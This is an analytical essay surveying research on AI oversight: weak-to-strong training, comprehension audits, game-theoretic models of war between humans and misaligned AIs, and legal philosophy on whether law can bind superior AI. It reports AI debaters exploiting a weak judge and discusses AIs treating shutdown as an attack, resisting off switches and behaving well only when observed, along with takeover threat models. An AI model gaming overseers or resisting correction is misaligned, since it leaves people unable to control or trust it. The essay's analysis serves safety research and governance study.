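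A strong model trained on a weaker teacher's answers can outperform the teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task, and the answers mainly show it what the teacher wants. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 translations and gets a fifth of the marks wrong at random. A pupil who already speaks both languages will see that the marks generally follow accuracy, and may become more accurate than the teacher. But if the teacher wrongly fails every translation that contains slang, a clever pupil will learn to avoid slang, and may learn that mistake more thoroughly than a weaker pupil would.

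More recently, researchers have used debate to train models and have run into a similar problem. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, returning to debate the same year, found that it led to less gaming of the reward than ordinary training with AI feedback.

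### When there is too much to read

Overseers can fall behind an AI system even when they could understand any single piece of its work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They quote an Anthropic employee: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

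They looked for signs of this in public software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for code with traces of it. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. The leading AI companies' private projects may differ.

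Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff understand their research, instead of testing the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the staff responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff would have to explain what they did, why, and how it could fail, without an AI system to answer for them. At least one person would have to understand each important part. If nobody did, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody did. After repeated failures, the team could lose its right to release anything.

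The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single project that nobody understands.

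No company has tried such audits yet. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be reluctant to fail it, and companies in a race will want to weaken the rules. Staff could also pass by learning an explanation that an AI system gave them earlier, even if the explanation was wrong. Staff wouldn't have to explain why AI models behave as they do, because nobody fully understands that, so a team could pass while knowing little about its model's goals.

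If the audits worked, they would also slow the research to a speed people can follow. That slowdown is the purpose for Bodkin and colleagues, who think people should oversee self-improving AI until there is strong evidence that it is safe without human oversight. A company that expects its rivals to continue at full speed may see the slowdown as the main objection to the audits.

### A conference changes its rules

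The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, has already had to act on a milder version of this problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each received about 800 papers, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing.

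It limited each author to five papers and made the papers public with the authors' names on them. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they say how they used it. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, all listed authors must be human and are responsible for what they submit.

The most unusual rule is that every paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work in person. A computer may be able to certify that a proof is correct, but it can't confirm that the author knows why the result matters or could answer a question about it on stage. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The video is close to a comprehension audit, except that authors can rehearse and nobody asks them questions.

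Even with the limits, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, which is above the committee's range. The committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total nearly 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch them.

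## Is the risk greatest when the two sides are nearly equal?

If oversight fails, people may one day face AI systems that have different goals and no longer follow instructions. A much weaker side would probably give way, but if the two sides were about equally strong, each might think it could win a conflict. That would make convergence, when AI catches up with human capabilities, the most dangerous period.

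Political scientists have long argued about whether countries with equal power are more likely to go to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies their theories to misaligned AI systems that are roughly as powerful as people. He sees a significant chance of war, but equal power matters less in his explanation than one might expect.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen, since they destroy things both sides want. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth $50 − $20, or $30, to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $45 and $55.

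More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

p − a and p + b.

The width of this range is a + b, whatever the value of p. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the range for its share moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90. A gets a better deal, but the range is still $40 wide. So in the basic model, equality makes war neither more nor less likely.

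The model assumes that people can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, or can find a substitute for dividing it. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He thinks rational leaders fight mainly because they misjudge each other's strength or determination, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that these problems make war possible but not certain.

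### When both sides expect to win

If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

The best reason to think that near-equality is dangerous is that overconfidence on both sides can then more easily rule out a deal. If the sides are equal, this happens when each overestimates its chance of winning by just over 20 percentage points. If one side's true chance is 95%, it can overestimate by only five points, so the other side would have to believe its own chance was above 40% when it was really 5%.

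The two sides can't easily correct such mistakes by talking, because each has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians badly underestimated Japan's army. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and that revealing Japan's plan for winning would have spoiled it.

Goldstein expects these problems to be worse between humans and AIs. Nobody has fought such a war, so neither side could learn from earlier ones. Biological weapons might not harm software, and developers can't fully explain how their systems make plans. Test scores don't help much, since nobody can convert one of METR's time horizons into a chance of winning a war.

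Uncertainty alone wouldn't rule out a deal, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But Goldstein thinks humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people will assume AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Those people would put their chance of winning at 100%. They might not even realise they were starting a war. An engineer who deletes a system may think she is doing routine maintenance, while other AI systems regard it as an attack.

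### When one side is gaining

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning, they may fight because those chances are about to change. Suppose humans and AIs have a prize worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war now keeps both prizes, and humans lose c by fighting a war in either period, whether or not they win. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now, so war now is worth 2 × 0.9 − c, or 1.8 − c, to them.

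The most the AIs can offer for peace is all of the first prize. They can't make a believable promise about the second prize, because by then they will be stronger and can demand a new deal. Humans will then have to accept anything slightly better than fighting. If humans' chance of winning has dropped to 75% by then, peace is worth 1 + 0.75 − c = 1.75 − c to them, so they do better to fight now.

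| Humans' chance now | Humans' chance later | Value of war now | Value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.8 − c | 1.75 − c | War |
| 90% | 85% | 1.8 − c | 1.85 − c | Peace |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 − c | 1.5 − c | Peace |
| 50% | 20% | 1.0 − c | 1.2 − c | Peace |

In the first row, humans start a war even though they are much stronger and would remain stronger later. When the two sides are equal, they stay at peace. The speed of change can therefore matter more than the size of the gap.

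Humans with a 90% chance of winning a war fight if they expect that chance to fall below 80%. Humans this strong are hard to buy off because they can already expect to get most of the first prize, so an offer of all of it adds little. The losses from war don't affect their decision because they effectively suffer them either way. If they wait, the AIs can use the threat of war to push them into a deal that is no better than fighting.

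Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. For humans, those terms might include giving up farmland, electricity or the right to switch AI systems off.

Slow change can still lead to war. If there were ten periods instead of two, war now would be worth 9 − c. Peace with a later chance of 85% would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.85 − c, or 8.65 − c, so even a fall from 90% to 85% would lead to war. Humans with an even chance would also fight if they expected it to drop to 40%. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) similarly finds that slow but persistent shifts can cause wars, sometimes after a delay.

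Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AI: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Some possible deals would also shift the balance of power. AIs would gain some power if people allowed them a limited right to improve themselves, and would lose some by accepting an off switch. Goldstein compares this with the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, when control of the high ground would have given either side a military advantage.

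Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain wars over strategic territory, wars to stop a rising rival, and surprise attacks where striking first gives a big advantage. He adds that a state may attack because staying armed indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. People who had to guard every power station against AI might eventually reason the same way.

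Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises a more hopeful argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a country's rivals can see it building up its forces, it knows they will attack before it finishes, so it doesn't begin the build-up. On this view, preventive wars require some uncertainty about the build-up.

AI is an unusual rising power because the side that stands to lose is building it. A government could order a company not to train its next model, so nobody would need to attack a data centre to stop it. But the company may profit from a stronger model even if humanity as a whole becomes weaker, and it may keep its best systems secret.

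### What wars between countries suggest

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether equal power prevents wars. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that an imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. But a stronger country will also demand more. Powell (1996) explains in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that these effects work against each other, so theory alone doesn't settle the question.

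Statistical studies haven't settled the question either. Among those Powell lists, one found that equality was safer, two found that imbalance was safer, and others found no significant relationship. One found that equality was safer in the 19th century and more dangerous in the 20th.

Later researchers also disagree. Moul (2003) found very strong evidence that approximate equality encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, found no relationship between equality and war from 1816 to 2001. Equally strong countries did have more military disputes, but this link disappeared once he accounted for how, when and where the countries had formed. Countries in the same region often develop under similar conditions, so they tend to be about equally strong, and they presumably also have more to quarrel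 about.

*Gravitating toward War* finds that unequal pairs of countries seem less likely to fight, but that power itself makes conflict more likely. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), there is still no consensus.

Powell's own model suggests that the risk of war depends more on whether each side's share of the benefits matches its power than on whether the two sides are equal. War is least likely when a country that could win 30% of the time already has about 30% of what is in dispute. AI systems currently own nothing. If their losses from fighting equaled a fifth of the value of what is in dispute, they would prefer war to having nothing once their chance of winning exceeded 20%. People could still avoid war by offering AI systems enough, but might not know how much to offer. The danger could therefore begin well before the two sides were equal.

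There is also some direct evidence that expected changes in power matter. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated countries' future chances of winning wars and found that a country was more likely to be attacked if its chances were about to improve. This study is more relevant to AI than the studies of equality because it measures what leaders could have expected at the time.

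A better-known figure comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. He concluded that 12 had ended in war, according to researchers at New York University who repeated the study. Sixteen hand-picked cases can't give a reliable probability. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes one of the exceptions, in which Spain and Portugal avoided a war over the New World in the 1490s. The pope backed a settlement, and both crowns feared excommunication, but no one has comparable authority over both people and AIs.

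### Keeping a war limited

Countries at war often hold back, for example by sparing each other's cities or refusing to use poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they can do this because some limits, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons, are obvious to everyone. He called such limits focal points.

Goldstein gives an example with these payoffs, in which the first number is the AIs' and the second is the humans':

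| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AIs fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. An obvious limit can give them that confidence.

Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AIs would have few obvious limits. AIs may have no civilians or cities, so an agreement to spare civilians would protect only one side. Data centres may be in cities, which would make it hard to attack AIs without killing people.

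Goldstein may be too pessimistic about this. Fearon thinks a few countries would probably solve a problem of this kind if coordination were the only obstacle, because they could talk to each other. People and AIs could presumably do the same. They could also trade different kinds of things, such as the safety of a city for the safety of a data centre. Goldstein himself mentions a version of this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that each side publish a "price list" of what it would destroy in return for each attack.

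### Would there be two sides?

The model has only two sides, but people might enlist AIs against each other, as one of Ngo's readers expected.

Goldstein replies that a war doesn't require all AIs to take part or to have a government. One very capable system might be enough, or many copies acting together, or a loose group fighting a guerrilla war inside an existing country. The AIs involved would still need enough power to compete with human states. This only partly answers the objection, because with several sides, a group that was losing ground could look for allies instead of attacking.

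Countries may also fight each other over AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that the first country to develop superintelligence may become so powerful that nobody can hold it to its promises. Its rivals might therefore attack before that happens, even if they would have been willing to accept a share of the benefits. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader put the chance below 10%, because the country would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons.

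Another objection is that AI systems may not have goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein thinks many will, because training can go wrong and because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But better-aligned goals can prevent a war even if they don't match perfectly. Suppose humans and AIs agree about how to use $70 of Fearon's $100 and dispute only the other $30. If a fight still costs each side $20, even a side certain to win would gain only $10 by fighting, so both would prefer an equal split that gives them $15 each.

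### Peace without safety

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems in a wide middle range of power, much like the moderately powerful systems in his work with Salib. Much stronger systems could win with almost no losses, so they would have little reason to bargain.

Fearon's example shows how bad peace might be for humans at that point. Suppose $100 is at stake, and humans have a 1% chance of winning a war that would cost them $20 and the AIs 50 cents. Fighting is worth −$19 to humans, so they would rather accept nothing than fight. It is worth $98.50 to the AIs, so they will never offer more than $1.50. The model predicts peace, but humans get almost nothing. They might give up their farmland and power stations without resisting, and starve.

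The risk of war may therefore fall once AI is far ahead, while the risk to people keeps rising. Their survival would depend mainly on the AIs' goals.

If AI passed through the middle range within a year or two, there would be little time to negotiate, and humans would have a strong reason to attack early.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's first recommendation is to measure AI better, especially the abilities that matter in war. He also recommends war games and research into how AI systems work. Better information should make it less likely that both sides expect to win. It wouldn't solve the problem of shifting power, and could make it worse by showing people how fast they were losing ground. Delaney raises a similar worry about countries that learn more about their rivals' AI. Powell describes how Britain in the 1930s was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and moved towards war as it learned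 that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

Still, secrecy is probably worse. People can't stop a dangerous build-up that they don't know about.

He also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI from improving itself, which would directly address the shift in power. In the two-period example, a cap that kept humans' later chance of winning at 80% or more would remove their reason to attack. If people look further ahead, the cap has to be tighter. In the ten-period version, it has to keep their chance at about 89% or more. A cap also requires trust, since a company or country that obeys it falls behind one that cheats. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people doesn't solve this enforcement problem either.

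Some of Goldstein's other suggestions conflict. He says people could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But he also suggests making it hard for AIs to unite against humanity by building many different kinds and encouraging them to identify with existing countries, and a separate AI state would help AIs unite.

Finally, he would let AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. That pattern comes entirely from human countries, and AIs, unlike human voters, can be copied. In a country with 50 million voters, a developer could make 60 million copies of one system. If each copy had a vote, people would lose control of their government without a war. The country could instead reserve a tenth of the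 seats in parliament for AIs. But if AIs came to do most of the country's work and run most of its defences, their share of the seats would no longer match their power, and in Powell's model such a mismatch makes war more likely.

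## Does the rule of law need rough equality?

Most people never have to bargain under the threat of war. Neighbours who quarrel over a fence can go to court. The weaker one doesn't need to be able to win a fight, because the police are stronger than both of them and will enforce the judgment. But the police might not be able to enforce it against a neighbour who was stronger than they were.

For AI, this raises three separate questions:

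- Can law bind AI systems, so that they follow rules they would rather break?
- Can law protect people who are weaker than the AIs around them?
- If AIs hold public authority, for example as judges or regulators, can people hold them to account?

The rule of law can hold in some respects and fail in others. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced debts between slaveholders but gave enslaved people almost no protection. A central bank could obey every law that applied to it and still escape real scrutiny if nobody outside understood what it was doing.

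### Hobbes, Hume and Hart

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people need law because they are about equally dangerous. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. AI systems can gain experience faster than people, because they can run as thousands of copies and share what each one learns.

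Equality can lead people to fight. If two people want the same field, each has some hope of getting it, and each may attack first for fear that the other will. Hobbes concluded that they need a common power strong enough to frighten them both, and that without one there is no law. Even the strongest person has a reason to accept this arrangement, since others could attack him in his sleep. But it creates a new inequality, because the ruler must be far stronger than any subject. An AI ruler might keep the peace between people very well, but their equality with each other would not restrain the AI.

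A century later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, argued that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining different circumstances. If everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property. In a shipwreck, people would grab whatever kept them afloat, and nobody would call it theft.

Hume then imagined a species living among us that could reason but was too weak, in body and mind, to resist us or make us regret hurting it. He thought we should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. They couldn't own anything, because "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold it. If AIs were that much stronger than people, a kind AI might let a family keep its house for centuries, but the family could appeal only to the AI's kindness. Sparrow, following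 Pettit, calls this condition domination.

Hume's passage makes a moral claim, that the strong would owe the weak no justice, and a prediction, that rules of justice would never develop between them. One can reject the moral claim and still worry that the prediction is right. *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape its conventions. The weak would live under conventions that the strong had made for their own convenience.

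The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart turned these ideas into a theory of what any legal system must contain. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed five plain facts about people and argued that, given these facts, no society could survive without certain rules. He stressed that the facts could have been otherwise. For advanced AI, some of them might be:

| Hart's fact about people | What it makes necessary | How advanced AI might differ |
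|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability**: anyone can suffer injury or death | Rules against violence | Backup copies could make a system very hard to destroy |
| **Approximate equality**: nobody can dominate the others for long without help | Compromise and mutual restraint | A system could run many copies and never sleep |
| **Limited altruism**: people are neither angels nor devils | Rules of restraint, which angels wouldn't need and devils wouldn't keep | Depends on what training produces |
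| **Limited resources**: food and shelter are scarce | Property and promises | Needs chips and energy instead of food |
| **Limited understanding and willpower**: short-term gains tempt people | Penalties for those who cheat | Might follow its long-term interests more steadily |

Scarcity would still give AIs a reason to want property rules among themselves, but those rules need not include people.

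Hart thought approximate equality also made punishment possible. In a town of 1,000 equally strong people, 50 of them thieves, the law's supporters outnumber the thieves 19 to one. But if one thief were as strong as 1,000 ordinary people, the other 999 couldn't restrain him even if the other 49 thieves helped. Hart expected that in such a world the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. He saw something similar in international law, where countries differ so much in strength that organised punishment had been impossible and the law had covered only matters that no country considered vital.

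The town could still have law if the strong man supported it. Hart's argument requires only that the law's supporters be stronger than its enemies, so law is compatible with great inequality between individuals. However, the supporters then decide whom the law protects. Hart warned that a society has to protect enough of its members to enforce the rules, but not all of them. His examples of societies that left some people unprotected included slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. He added that centralised courts and police increase the risk, because rulers can use them for "the oppression of numbers with whose support it can dispense".

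### Protecting those who can't retaliate

The obvious reply is that law and morality already protect people who couldn't hurt anyone. A newborn baby can inherit a house, and a court will stop her parents from selling it to pay their own debts. Nobody respects her property for fear of what she might do. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, understandably calls Hume's paragraph about the powerless creatures controversial.

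The baby's right to the house is as enforceable as anyone's, so it seems inadequate for Hume to answer, as he could, that humanity rather than justice protects her. A better defence of Hume and Hart is that other adults, who are at least as strong as her parents, support her against them. Her case leaves open whether protectors need strength, though the person they protect doesn't. If people were much weaker than AIs, their protectors would presumably have to be other AIs, or people with tools powerful enough to restrain AIs. Hanson's hope that AIs will respect human savings depends on such protectors existing and on their extending the law's protection to people.

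Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians stood in the same position as his imaginary species of powerless creatures, and that Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity. The word "tempted" suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. If so, a stronger party may overestimate its superiority and stop restraining itself too early, abandoning kindness as well as justice.

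His other example is more encouraging. He wrote that men have enough physical force to keep women in subjection everywhere if they act together, but that women can usually win over some of them and so share in the rights of society. His explanation, which relies on women's charms, now seems dated. But a weaker group can gain a lot by dividing a stronger one, and people might be able to do the same if AIs had different goals from each other.

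### Treaties between unequal nations

Treaties between the United States and Native nations are a good test of these ideas because the balance of power shifted so far. The United States made its first written treaty with a Native nation, the Delaware, in 1778, when it was fighting Britain and needed to march soldiers across Delaware land. The treaty raised the possibility that the Delaware might lead a new state with representation in Congress. Over about the next 90 years, the United States ratified roughly 370 treaties with Native nations, while its population grew from about four million in 1790 to nearly 39 million in 1870.

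The United States kept its promises best while it needed allies or feared a costly war. In 1868, after the Lakota leader Red Cloud and his allies had forced the army to abandon a line of forts, the Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. It required the consent of three quarters of adult Sioux men for any later transfer. Prospectors found gold there in the 1870s, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. By then Congress had stopped making treaties with Native nations, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that it could break the existing ones without their agreement.

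So far this supports Hume and Hart, and it resembles Fearon's problem of a rising power that can't make believable promises about the future. But the treaties didn't become worthless. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s gave tribes in western Washington a right to as much as half of the harvestable fish. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the Court held that the Creek Nation's reservation in eastern Oklahoma, which the government had promised in the 1830s, still existed for purposes of criminal law.

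None of these tribes could have threatened the United States with force, so law can protect a much weaker party, even against the government whose courts apply it. But the protection often came a century late, after the tribes had lost most of their land and many of their people. It also depended on judges who took old promises seriously, and on tribal members who by then could vote and hire lawyers as able as the government's. The tribes were outmatched in numbers, weapons and wealth, but not in intelligence. People who couldn't follow an AI's legal arguments might find it much harder to win such a case.

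### Children and animals

Children get more protection than treaties gave Native nations, but adults have unusual reasons to protect children. They love their own children, they were all children once, and they will depend on today's children in old age. Even so, Britain did not pass a general law against cruelty to children until 1889, 67 years after it outlawed cruelty to cattle. AI systems would have none of these reasons to protect humans unless developers managed to create some equivalent.

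Animals are probably a closer and less comforting comparison, because the law bans some cruelty to them but mostly permits the kinds that people find useful. Since 1958, US federal law has generally required slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs unconscious before killing them. The law doesn't cover chickens, which make up more than nine tenths of the land animals that Americans slaughter for food. An owner who kept a dog the way many farms keep pigs might face prosecution. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs or less able to suffer, but people want different things from them.

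Some kinds of legal standing don't require any ability. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand are legal persons, as corporations are. The river can have rights because people act on its behalf. By contrast, legal systems once treated slaves, women and indigenous peoples as property or dependants, and these groups won recognition through long moral and political struggle. Chesterman thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but at present should not, partly because companies might use them to escape blame. He also wonders if the question will one day be whether AIs recognise us.

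People in that position would have some advantages over pigs, because they can argue, keep records, remember promises and organise. But the people in power usually also needed something from the groups that won recognition in the past.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that treats people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and desertion. According to the paper, institutions may stop serving people if AI can replace them in all these roles, even if no AI rebels or wants power.

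The process could start with ordinary decisions, such as a company replacing staff with AI because its competitors have. As wages shrink, the government would collect more of its taxes from AI companies, pay more attention to what they want, and change the law to suit them. The people who lost their jobs would have less money and influence to oppose this, so the next change would be easier.

The output lost in a strike is a simple measure of people's leverage, which shrinks as AI does more of the work. In a ten-day general strike, a country loses ten days of output if people do all the work, but only half a day's if they do 5% of it and the rest can continue without them. A few people with essential jobs, such as air traffic controllers, could still have a lot of leverage. Governments also depend on soldiers being willing to obey. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers with orders to suppress a crowd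 joined it instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. A government with reliably obedient drones would not face this risk.

The Black Death suggests that being needed isn't enough to secure better treatment. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The plague killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's population in the 14th century, which made labour scarce and pushed wages up. In Western Europe, workers used their new bargaining power to weaken feudalism. English landlords tried to cap wages by law in 1351 but couldn't make the caps hold. In Eastern Europe, lords were strong enough to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger.

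The same shortage therefore made workers freer in one region and less free in another. A lord who needs peasants has reason to keep them alive and to stop them from leaving. Being useful gives people some safety, but control also depends on institutions that limit what the strong can do.

People can also keep their influence without working. Pensioners in rich democracies receive a large share of public spending, mainly because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. Norway already had a strong democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. Good institutions that are already in place may therefore survive a fall in the value of human labour. But a vote matters only if officials count it and soldiers respect the result, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more worrying for a country that has also handed those jobs to AI.

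### Would AI systems value general rules?

AIs might leave people out of the law, but they might also have less use for law themselves. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, raises this second possibility. It argues that rules are valuable because people can't remember or process much information, are prone to favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits would have less reason to value the rule of law.

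For example, a speed limit of 20 miles an hour outside a school is too high when children are running about in fog and needlessly low at three in the morning. People accept it because nobody could work out and announce the right speed for every moment. A network of AI-driven cars might be able to do that, and the fixed limit would then be a hindrance.

But general rules also let people know what to expect and give them grounds to complain when an official breaks one. If an AI decided each planning application on its merits, with no published rules, a homeowner couldn't tell whether it had treated her fairly or punished her for criticising it. She would still need rules even if the AI could decide without them. AIs with conflicting goals might also need rules for dealing with each other, since greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make them trustworthy.

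*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents may have. They become subjects of law in practice when they do things that the law would punish in a person. They use law when they sign contracts or try to enforce them. They make law when they draft, interpret or enforce it. A start-up's AI agent might take the first role by copying data from a website in breach of its terms, and the second by buying more data under a contract and then trying to sue the seller for failing to deliver. An example of the third is a law about water meters that ChatGPT wrote and a Brazilian city passed in 2023.

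To make AI agents obey, lawmakers could rely on penalties, such as confiscating a system's assets or switching it off. Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain g, the fine is F, and the chance of getting caught is d. A purely self-interested agent obeys only if

g < d × F.

A £20 million fine deters an agent from breaking the law for a £1 million gain only if the chance of getting caught is above 5%. If the agent is clever enough to reduce that chance to 1%, the fine would have to exceed £100 million. Kolt adds that developers may not want to build systems that lose money whenever they break the law, that people may not be able to switch off a superhuman system, and that such a system's motives may be so unlike ours that threats don't work.

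The alternative is an agent that obeys because it accepts the rules as standards for its own behaviour, which Hart called the internal point of view. This would be much better if developers could achieve it, but it is hard to distinguish from behaving well only when observed. An agent could also obey every word of the law and still do great harm. Kolt cites an example from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice.

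AI lawmakers might change rules faster than people can read them, justify them with reasoning that people can't follow, or set standards that only another AI could meet. Rules that adjust to each case in real time would hardly be law, because law is supposed to be general and public. AI could also detect every minor offence, which would make civil disobedience nearly impossible. And an AI system may help to write the rules that apply to it, as several Claude models did with the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's Claude.

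Kolt admits that some of this is familiar, since corporations and governments also have abilities that no individual has and influence the laws that govern them. He describes the law's record of controlling them as mixed. But people run corporations and governments, and other people can usually work out what they are doing if they get the documents.

### Six tests of an AI authority

Rost (2026) examines that last assumption in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He focuses on understanding, whereas Hobbes and Hart were mainly concerned with strength. He argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody had to state this assumption as long as all governments consisted of people.

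Rost imagines an AI authority that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. The example therefore tests what the capability gap does when the AI's goals are reasonably good. He applies six tests, each of which he first tries on an existing institution:

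| Test | What it asks | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Can the authority give reasons that people are able to assess? | Software that helps judges with sentencing |
| **Accountability** | Can people see what it does, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Central banks |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators |
| **Non-domination** | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission |
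| **Subsidiarity** | Does it leave alone whatever lower levels can handle? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws |
| **Resilience** | Can everything else keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 |

The AI authority fails four tests for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions, such as several AI systems that check each other, might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. Fixing those on legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, because nobody knows what it means to contest a decision whose reasons no human can understand. He leaves corrigibility open. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took power in 458 BC, resigned after 16 days although he could have stayed for six months. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have made trouble for him if he hadn't.

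The central bank is Rost's clearest example of how accountability works today. Elected politicians let experts set interest rates but keep three checks on them. The bank publishes its minutes, its governor must answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace her when her term ends. If the minutes are uninformative, the questioning may still expose a mistake.

Suppose each check fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together once in 1,000 cases. But all three depend on politicians and their advisers being able to judge whether the bank is doing well. If c is the chance that they can't, and p is the chance that each check fails for its own reasons, the chance that all three fail is

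c + (1 − c) × p³.

An AI authority could publish its full reasoning, answer every question and accept dismissal, and its overseers might still not know whether to dismiss it. Suppose each of these three checks has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then 0.1%. If there is also a 20% chance that the overseers don't understand the AI well enough to use any of the checks, the chance that all three fail rises to about 20%, or 200 times as high. Adding a fourth check that relied on the same understanding would hardly help.

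A weakness of the argument is that Rost defines a gap as "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. This makes it almost true by definition that the checks fail under a radical gap, and leaves open how large a gap has to be to count as one. The answer probably varies by task. People can use a computer to check a formal proof they could never have found themselves, and a farmer can judge a weather forecast without understanding meteorology. Rost himself suggests limiting AI authorities to areas where people can judge the results.

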